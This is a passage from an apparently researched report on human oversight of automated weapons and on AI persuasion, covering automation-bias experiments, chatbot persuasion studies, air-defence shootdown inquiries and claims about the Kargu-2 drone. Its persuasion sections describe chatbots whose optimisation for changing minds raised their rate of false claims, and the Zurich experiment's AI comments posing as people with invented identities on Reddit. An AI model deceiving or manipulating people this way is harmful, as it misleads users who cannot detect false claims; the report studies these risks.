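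Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, neither explaining the AI's advice nor showing its confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. Kahn and colleagues point to research suggesting that designs work best when they make people think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

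Reviewers could also form their own judgement before they see the machine's. Participants in both the aircraft and the drone experiments did this, and many still deferred to the machine, so it clearly isn't enough. Whether it helped at all is unknown, because neither experiment included a group that saw the machine's advice first.

A second reviewer could catch some of what the first one misses. If both reject 40% of the wrong targets and their mistakes are independent, 36 of the 100 wrong targets get through instead of 60, but the number of valid targets rejected rises from 45 to about 88. If the second reviewer instead tends to miss the same errors and catches only 10% of those 60, 54 get through. This is quite plausible, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. A second reviewer would probably help more if she had different evidence,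 such as footage from another angle, and didn't know what the first had decided.

None of the experiments here separately measured whether a forced delay makes decisions safer. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked over their first answer, but looking at the image longer couldn't bring back the missing symbol. A delay is probably most useful when the reviewer can use it to get new information, for example by calling a unit near the target.

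The evidence is better for regularly giving people the job back. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that intermittently returning control to operators can prevent complacency. Bainbridge similarly suggested letting plant operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Targeting software could withhold its recommendations in some cases, so that officers have to find the targets themselves, which would also show whether they still can. Bainbridge advised against adding artificial computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Secretly adding wrong targets to a real list could also make officers stop trusting the software, and it would be dangerous if they failed to catch one.

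Engineers could also divide the work in advance, so that the machine does only the parts it does better. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined tried this. The average gain over the better of the person or the machine working alone was 0.22, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87, so we can't yet tell whether it works.

### Are trained crews different?

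Unlike people who do a drone task online for a few minutes, trained crews know their equipment, practise together and answer for what they do. The cadets made fewer than half as many errors as comparable civilians, which suggests that results from the general public may exaggerate the problem for soldiers.

Other evidence suggests that training doesn't always prevent automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts as well as beginners, and the type of participant made no significant difference in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined. Kahn and colleagues studied cadets rather than experienced officers. They call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they recommend repeating it with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers.

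Real work may also be harder than the experiments in ways that training doesn't fix. The cadets typically spent 12 minutes on the whole survey and had nothing else to watch. The advice they received was wrong about half the time. A useful military system would be wrong much less often, so an officer who had approved 300 correct recommendations in a row would have little reason to expect that the next one mistakenly targets a school. According to a review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

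Even a careful reviewer may have little influence if her orders are to trust the machine. Kahn and colleagues warn that standard procedures could make soldiers rely on software more than its accuracy justifies, in which case the fault lies with the commanders who wrote the procedures. Horowitz and Kahn see something similar in the fatal Patriot missile accidents of 2003, when established practice favoured the automated settings.

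## Experiments on how far AI persuades people

Unlike a reviewer who knows that a machine's output may be wrong, the people an influence campaign targets do not have the job of checking what they read for errors. The harm a campaign can do therefore depends partly on how easily a language model changes their minds.

Researchers usually test how persuasive AI is by randomly assigning some people to a persuasive message or conversation and others to a control group, then comparing the groups' opinions. Most of the effects below are in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who moves from 20 to 23 still disagrees, so a 3-point shift doesn't mean that 3% of people changed sides.

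*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found that AI and human communicators had about the same influence on attitudes and behaviour. Most of those experiments probably predate models that can hold a long conversation. In a 2025 study by Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, 4,829 participants read short texts, and those written by language models changed attitudes even on polarised policies such as an assault weapons ban.

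### Chatbots and voters

Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbot conversations about real elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes their experiment with more than 2,300 Americans, who exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The conversations increased support for the chatbot's candidate by around 2 to 3 points, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

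The effect was larger among people who had opposed the candidate than among supporters. According to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump.

Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections found shifts of about ten points. A test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced a shift of at least ten points. One plausible reason for the gap is that most Americans had held firm views about Trump for years, whereas few had thought much about psychedelics.

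Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Lin and colleagues' figure for chatbots is larger, but the two are not directly comparable because Lin and colleagues recorded preferences on a scale rather than votes.

### What makes a model more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied why some chatbots persuade better than others. They ran three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Across the versions of the chatbot, they moved attitudes by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

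The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and its access to personal data, which let them estimate the contribution of each.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| A reward model to choose replies, in open models | 2.3 |
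| A reward model to choose replies, in commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.4 |

Post-training is the training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the difference between them suggests that post-training can affect persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in scale does.

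The reward model was a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This increased the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign that runs its own small model could therefore get much of the persuasive power of a commercial one.

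Instructing models to use facts and evidence raised their average persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, or 27%. Telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing were all less effective. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the versions tested, and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training.

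These shares don't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and a chatbot told to use evidence may also sound more confident or better organised.

### How much personal data helps

Many people worry that AI will use personal data to find the argument that works best on each voter. The best-known evidence for this comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 Americans debated a social or political question for about ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating, such as their age, education and political affiliation.

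With these facts, GPT-4's odds of bringing people closer to its side were 81% higher than those of a human opponent without them (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). If 30% of people reached a given level of agreement after debating a human, 81% higher odds would mean about 44% did so after debating GPT-4. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a human's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Having the facts didn't measurably help human opponents.

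The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without it. Salvi and colleagues withdrew this claim in their *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. The estimated gain in odds is 49%, but the confidence interval runs from a 3% loss to a 128% gain, so the experiment doesn't show whether the data helped.

In the much larger 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal data added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1 point, whichever way the researchers used it. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), tailored messages were also not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

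All three studies gave each participant an issue and tested whether personal data helped the AI argue about it. Personal data may be more valuable for deciding which issue to raise with each person. A real campaign can, for example, talk about hospital closures only to people who live near a hospital that is closing.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with expert human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

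| Human persuaders | Number | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of humans.

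The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their 1-point gain in persuasion was not statistically significant, and the AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

When the researchers held the AI to roughly the coached debaters' length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than they were. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

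This suggests that a messaging service might remove much of an AI's persuasive advantage over a single skilled person by capping the length and speed of replies. The cap would not stop the AI from holding thousands of conversations at once, which no person can do.

### False claims as a by-product

If a chatbot persuades by making many claims, it matters whether the claims are true. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims from their 2025 experiments, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the more persuasive settings usually did worse:

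- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, and 78% of the time with other instructions.
- This version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.
- In open models, the reward model increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

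The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions in the study moved attitudes by 15.9 points and made 22.1 factual claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average version made 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. Multiplying these averages gives between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation for the most persuasive combinations, compared with about one for the average version.

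The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both this study and Lin's, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The falsehoods probably appear because a model asked for 25 facts runs out of solid ones.

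Rewarding a system only for changing minds can make it less accurate, even if nobody asks it to lie. In one experiment, a reward model scored replies by predicted opinion change, and accuracy fell slightly. A system that kept adjusting itself for months might become even less accurate.

An owner also can't count on the audience to object to false claims. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion.

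The trade-off isn't inevitable, though. Training open models on earlier persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, with no loss of persuasion. An owner who cared about accuracy could include it in the training goal and might lose little persuasion, but a covert campaign has little reason to do so.

In Lin's experiments, chatbots that promoted right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that promoted left-leaning ones. This held across countries and models, even though the researchers had told all the chatbots to stick to facts.

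### Donations and other actions

A changed opinion matters less to a campaign if nobody acts on it. In the last of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 participants a £1 bonus to keep or donate to Save the Children. Before deciding, each participant talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, or to an AI about an unrelated subject.

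Compared with the unrelated conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. The AI was about three times as effective, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 12 pence. People also find it much easier to give away a pound they have just received than their own money. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations.

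*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI also had sizable effects on actions such as signing a petition, but that effects on attitudes did not predict effects on behaviour. Conversations packed with information, which work best for changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to act. A model that is good at changing people's opinions about voting rules may therefore be no better than other models at keeping them from voting.

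### Does it help to know that the speaker is an AI?

There is little evidence that labels, a popular remedy, make AI less persuasive. In an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues (2025), about 1,600 Americans read AI-written policy messages that carried an AI label, a human-expert label or no label. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference, although about 95% of the participants who saw one believed it.

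Participants in Lin's conversation experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia noted, and many still moved towards its position. In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, about three out of four people who faced GPT-4 recognised it as an AI. Participants who thought their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards its position. This is only a correlation. People may find it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have concluded from the quality of the arguments that a machine had written them.

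Telling people about a chatbot's motives may protect them from its persuasion better than telling them it's a machine. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants, chosen at random, received a general warning before they talked to a chatbot. In one study, others received a warning that also described that chatbot's motives. As the title indicates, the intervention offered some protection. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's economic misconceptions when they saw it as politically biased, so suspicion can also make people resist true arguments.

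The label experiment used policy arguments, which a reader can judge without knowing who wrote them. Labels might matter much more for testimony, because an invented witness report loses nearly all its persuasive force once readers learn that software wrote it. For the same reason, a covert campaign is unlikely to label its accounts honestly, even if disclosure laws require it.

### The University of Zurich's test on Reddit

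Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure AI persuasion among people who didn't know they were in an experiment. For several months in 2024 and 2025, they posed as ordinary users and posted AI-written comments on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. Some accounts had invented life histories relevant to the discussion, including one presented as belonging to a survivor of sexual assault. Some comments also drew on personal traits that software had inferred from the recipient's earlier posts.

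ChangeMyView users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. In a draft summary, the researchers claimed that their AI-generated comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments.

The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025. They objected that users had not agreed to take part and that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The researchers replied that telling people would have spoiled the test, and that they had checked every comment before posting it. After Reddit threatened legal action and the university issued a warning, the researchers decided not to publish.

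The claim has therefore never gone through peer review, and it would be weak evidence even if every number were right. The researchers randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI comment, but they did not randomly assign posts to receive AI or human comments. The human figure came from whatever other users wrote, including hasty remarks that a carefully prepared comment should easily beat. Someone who gives a delta also does so publicly, after asking for counterarguments, so deltas are a poor guide to what people privately believe a month later.

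The episode shows that AI-written comments could pass as human for months in a forum full of people who enjoy picking arguments apart. It also leaves researchers with a problem, because the most realistic test of covert persuasion involves deceiving people, which is mostly what angered the users.

### Outside a paid survey

The large experiments recruited people online and paid them to take part in a conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, participants could stop after two exchanges without losing any pay, but they averaged seven. Even so, people who sign up for surveys may be unusually willing to read long political messages. Someone who gets an unexpected message from a stranger can ignore it, so a campaign's reach may matter more than how persuasive its messages are.

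The headline effects also come from questions participants answered right after the conversation. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their attitude experiments, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, and 2,782 responded. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable.

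Some of the persuasion was probably real, because a shift that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. But a campaign trying to influence an election would do best to talk to voters shortly before it, or repeatedly. Nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people get tired of them.

Participants in these experiments usually heard one persuader make one case, with nobody to point out false claims, whereas voters in an election also hear from the other side. If both parties used equally good chatbots, their effects might largely cancel out, as those of rival advertisements often do. They would be less likely to cancel out if only one side had such a system, or if its opponents didn't know it was running.

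## Accident inquiries into supervised weapons

Most volunteers in experiments know that their mistakes won't kill anyone, so evidence from people who faced that risk has to come from accidents. The best-documented ones involve air defence, much of which armies and navies automated decades ago because missiles arrive so fast. When a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators can often compare what the crew remembers with what the system recorded.

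### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system whose radar and computers track aircraft and help the crew fire missiles. The crew, not Aegis, judged the aircraft hostile and chose to target it. Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key, so a human was in the loop.

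Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the aircraft's flight and the buttons that operators pressed. The report shows how far the crew's beliefs differed from these data shortly before the missiles hit.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or remembered by the crew |
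|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Above 12,000 feet and climbing | Descending, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Identification code | One that any aircraft can send | One linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside its assigned airway | Veering into an attack position |

The misidentification began with IFF (identification friend or foe), which queries an aircraft's transponder by radio and reads the code in the reply. One operator selected the airliner on his screen, but the area from which his console accepted replies didn't automatically move with the aircraft. For about 90 seconds, that area stayed near the airport at Bandar Abbas, which the Iranian military also used. The operator saw an F-14 code, which could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. He announced an F-14, and hardly anyone questioned it. One officer jumped up and called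 out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.

The altitude error is harder to explain. A petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. He may have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Navy medical experts suggested that under stress he unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him, and later said he had "no reason to doubt" the people who made them.

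Rogers was also fighting a gun battle with Iranian boats, and the large screens he relied on couldn't show altitude. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the threat and deciding to fire. He had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until the aircraft was about 12 miles away. During that delay of more than a minute, he received the false reports that the aircraft was descending.

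The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching from a military airfield and ignoring warnings. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from his combat system.

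Some evidence for Fogarty's view comes from USS Sides, another American ship about 18 miles away. Some of its crew thought the aircraft was a civilian flight, and its captain judged that it was no threat. But he wasn't in a gun battle, and the aircraft wasn't heading for his ship.

The case is strong evidence that a human decision isn't a sure safeguard, since people drew false conclusions from largely correct data. But it doesn't show that Aegis should have made the decision. Crowe pointed out that the system couldn't identify types of aircraft, and a program that fired at any unresponsive aircraft approaching from Iran could have killed the same passengers.

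### Three Patriot incidents in 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to intercept ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar. They shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

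The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The crew queried the aircraft's IFF transponder, received no reply and fired. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they had about one minute to decide.

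The British board of inquiry found several faults that contributed to the shootdown. Programmers had based the software's criteria on anti-radiation missiles worldwide, so the criteria were broad enough to include a Tornado descending to land. Criteria based only on Iraq's known weapons would have been safer. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the airmen didn't know about. The battery had no codes loaded for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture.

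If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, and the delay would probably have saved two lives. Rogers, by contrast, gained nothing from waiting because the new reports were wrong.

The engineering psychologist John Hawley worked on Patriot for decades and later studied the shootdowns for the Army. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes how the second shootdown, of a US Navy F/A-18, happened despite a new precaution. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a missile launched, but they left the system itself in automatic mode.

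Radar interference then created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but with the system in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. He either didn't know that his order would have this effect or forgot under pressure. The interceptor searched for the false missile and locked on to the F/A-18 instead.

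In the third incident, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reported that the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter. The pilot took the Patriot for an enemy air-defence system. The mistake was dangerous even without anyone on the ground firing, because the pilot also had to interpret a machine's signal quickly.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of these missiles caused damage or deaths. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. But if we add these two engagements to the nine against real missiles, 18% of the total destroyed a friendly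 aircraft. Even a low error rate can produce a large share of false targets when real targets are rare, which was also the problem for the classifier searching for a few military vehicles among many civilian ones.

### How the Army came to trust automatic mode

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There were far fewer ambiguous objects there than in the airspace over a battlefield. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army instructed units not to use the automatic mode. Crews then used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because people couldn't manage those engagements by hand. According to Hawley, the apparent success made the Army complacent.

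He warned about this in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the 2003 shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

The British board called the crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", although their training covered generic threats and neglected false alarms. Hawley thought Patriot training was too short, and the Army's own board criticised its "rote drills". These accounts are compatible, since soldiers can pass every required test without learning when to doubt the machine. The Army had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, so their tendency towards automation bias came partly from following instructions.

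After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This formally gave people more control, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested during the war.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley, like Bainbridge, doubted that people could supervise such a system reliably. The Army began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but he reported similar errors in later tests when events did not follow the script.

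### USS Gettysburg in 2024

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting a carrier group from an attack by Yemen's Houthi movement in the Red Sea when it fired at two US Navy F/A-18s. One missile destroyed an F/A-18 and another narrowly missed the second, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Nobody died or suffered major injuries. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported that the ship's crew had identified the destroyed jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's crew first thought the ship's missile was heading for a Houthi weapon, until it turned towards them.

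The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. In a statement quoted by Janes, it blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which presumably means that people with doubts didn't press them hard enough. An officer on the Vincennes voiced a correct doubt and it changed nothing, so the Navy seems to have had a similar problem again 36 years later.

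The Navy's explanation focuses mostly on people, but Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also mentions a long pattern of equipment failures. Better teamwork might not have been enough if the crew's equipment kept giving them incomplete information.

### Causes and control

The older cases are easier to break down by cause.

| | Vincennes | Tornado | F/A-18 in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and equipment | Sensor data accurate | Missile criteria too broad; faulty transponder | Interference created a false track |
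| Interface | No altitude on large screens; IFF search area moved by hand | Displays poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft | Same displays; readying a launcher could fire it |
| Training | Inexperienced officer in a key air-defence post | Little practice with false alarms | Emphasis on rote drills |
| Command | Guidance to label all aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" | Weak rules for firing; poor links to headquarters | Launchers on standby, but system left in automatic mode |

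Every column includes a decision that somebody made well before the accident. On the Vincennes, for example, the airliner was labelled "unknown assumed enemy" soon after take-off, so the crew were looking for proof that it was harmless. Crist later ordered a correction to the guidance behind that label.

The four parts of control failed to different degrees. Understanding was weakest in the F/A-18 case, where an officer fired a missile without meaning to. The crew in the Tornado case had the least useful information. A working transponder or a better link to headquarters would probably have revealed the mistake. Rogers had more time and better data available, but the people who passed him the data had misread them.

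In all three cases, people had some power to stop the attack. Rogers could have chosen not to turn the key. Aegis also required another officer to authorise steps before launch, and the tapes show one operator pressing a button more than 20 times while he waited for this. The delay could have given the crew a chance to reconsider, but they seem to have treated it only as an obstacle. A Patriot operator could halt an engagement or abort a missile in flight, but this was useful only if they suspected an error. For the Gettysburg, the Navy's statement about weak backup and cohesion suggests that poor information was a bigger problem than any lack of means to stop the attack.

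One could also have named the captain or crew responsible for each weapon beforehand, but it is harder to say whether their position made it fair to hold them accountable for the result.

### Who took the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame when a complex system fails, even if that person had little control over it. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation and can hide the part that designers and managers played. Her examples are civilian, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where early news reports blamed operators whose instruments had misled them.

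The press coverage of the Vincennes partly fits this pattern. When the first findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the findings blamed the sailors, not the Aegis system. But the sailors had misread the data, and Crowe also recommended better displays and placed the principal responsibility on Iran.

The disciplinary outcome doesn't fit this idea. Another copy of the U.S. Department of Defense report shows that Crist's endorsement mentioned an administrative censure of one person, and that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the censure should be withdrawn. Nobody in the Navy faced discipline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

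The crew that shot down the Tornado was also not blamed. US Central Command found that the crew had followed procedures and cited the aircraft's transponder as a factor, according to Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report*. British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

Elish's idea fits the F/A-18 case best. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, saying he had enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Even if the officer should have acted faster, the reprimand would have punished him for the last in a series of mistakes that began with other people's decisions about training and automatic mode.

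The Gettysburg case doesn't settle much yet. The Navy said it had taken "appropriate accountability actions", according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, but that phrase doesn't show whether a watch officer or an admiral bore the consequences.

So operators don't always become a crumple zone that absorbs the blame. Armed forces have their own reasons to protect people who fire in what they believe is self-defence, and this can create the opposite problem. If the crew acted reasonably and the inquiry spreads the remaining fault over many small causes, the victims' families may find that nobody is held responsible for the deaths. This is close to a responsibility gap, although none of these machines had goals of its own.

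### From inquiries to risk

Inquiries can't show how often supervised weapons make mistakes, because an inquiry usually starts only after a mistake. If 100 crews see a doubtful track and 99 hold fire, only the crew that fired is investigated. Hawley heard of several close calls with Patriot in 1991, but there was no crash to investigate. The same problem affects studies that compare disasters, such as *Meaning-less Human Control*, which covers Iran Air 655, the Patriot cases and two other airliners. These studies can identify recurring weaknesses, but they leave out the cases in which people intervened successfully.

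The evidence also depends on what governments record and share. Fogarty never had the airliner's black box or wreckage, so he couldn't establish whether the pilots had heard the warnings. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* noted that British investigators had trouble getting American technical data in a usable format.

Without the tapes from the Vincennes, the crew's sincere but mistaken memories might have become the official history. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that Crowe had first told the public the airliner was at 7,000 to 9,000 feet and diving. One operator on the ship remembered it at 7,800 feet when it was 10 miles away, and said he couldn't get this out of his mind. The tapes showed it at almost 13,000 feet at that distance. It came down through 7,800 feet only after the missiles hit,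 as it fell towards the sea.

These cases are also hard to apply to attacks on the ground. An air-defence crew usually sees a limited number of aircraft, many of which follow published routes and carry transponders. A munition searching a town may pass hundreds of civilian vehicles and people with no signal to identify them, which should make misidentification more likely. But officers planning a ground attack often have hours to check a target, while Rogers had less than four minutes. Whether they use those hours depends on how many targets they have to check and what their commanders expect of them.

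## Reports from current wars

The investigators who studied the Vincennes had the ship's own data tapes. Armies still at war rarely release comparable records, so most of what we know about AI in current wars comes from people with a stake in what others believe about it.

It therefore matters who makes each claim. A UN report is an official record that its authors have to defend, though headlines may overstate its findings. A named general risks his reputation but has reasons to exaggerate the enemy's weapons. Anonymous officers can reveal what their army would rather hide, but outsiders usually can't check how much they saw. Manufacturers know their products best but want to sell them. Wreckage can support claims from any of these sources, but it is better evidence of a weapon's capabilities than of what it did.

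### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous claim about an autonomous weapon in combat comes from Libya. In March 2021, a UN Panel of Experts described an offensive near Tripoli a year earlier, in which forces supporting the UN-backed government routed troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the panel's statement that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down and "remotely engaged" convoys and retreating soldiers. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets" without needing a data link to an operator.

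The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small quadcopter that dives onto its target. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision. KPBS (2021) reported only that the drone "purports" to use machine learning and real-time image processing.

The passage doesn't prove that a machine chose to kill anyone. The word "or" leaves open which weapons attacked the convoys. "Programmed to attack" describes what the weapons could do, but a crew could still have flown a Kargu-2 by hand that day. The panel reported significant casualties among Haftar's forces, but it attributed the attacks on them to ordinary drones and autonomous weapons together. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) calls this a "possible use" of autonomous weapons and notes that the panel did not say for certain that they killed people.

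A log from one of the munitions, or testimony from its crew, could show whether a person picked the target. Without either, the official record is evidence that weapons able to attack by themselves were present, but it does not establish whether any of them chose a target without a person.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known reports from Gaza concern a targeting decision-support system. Abraham's (2024) investigation for +972 Magazine, *‘Lavender’*, described software that the Israeli army used to mark people as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. His sources were anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

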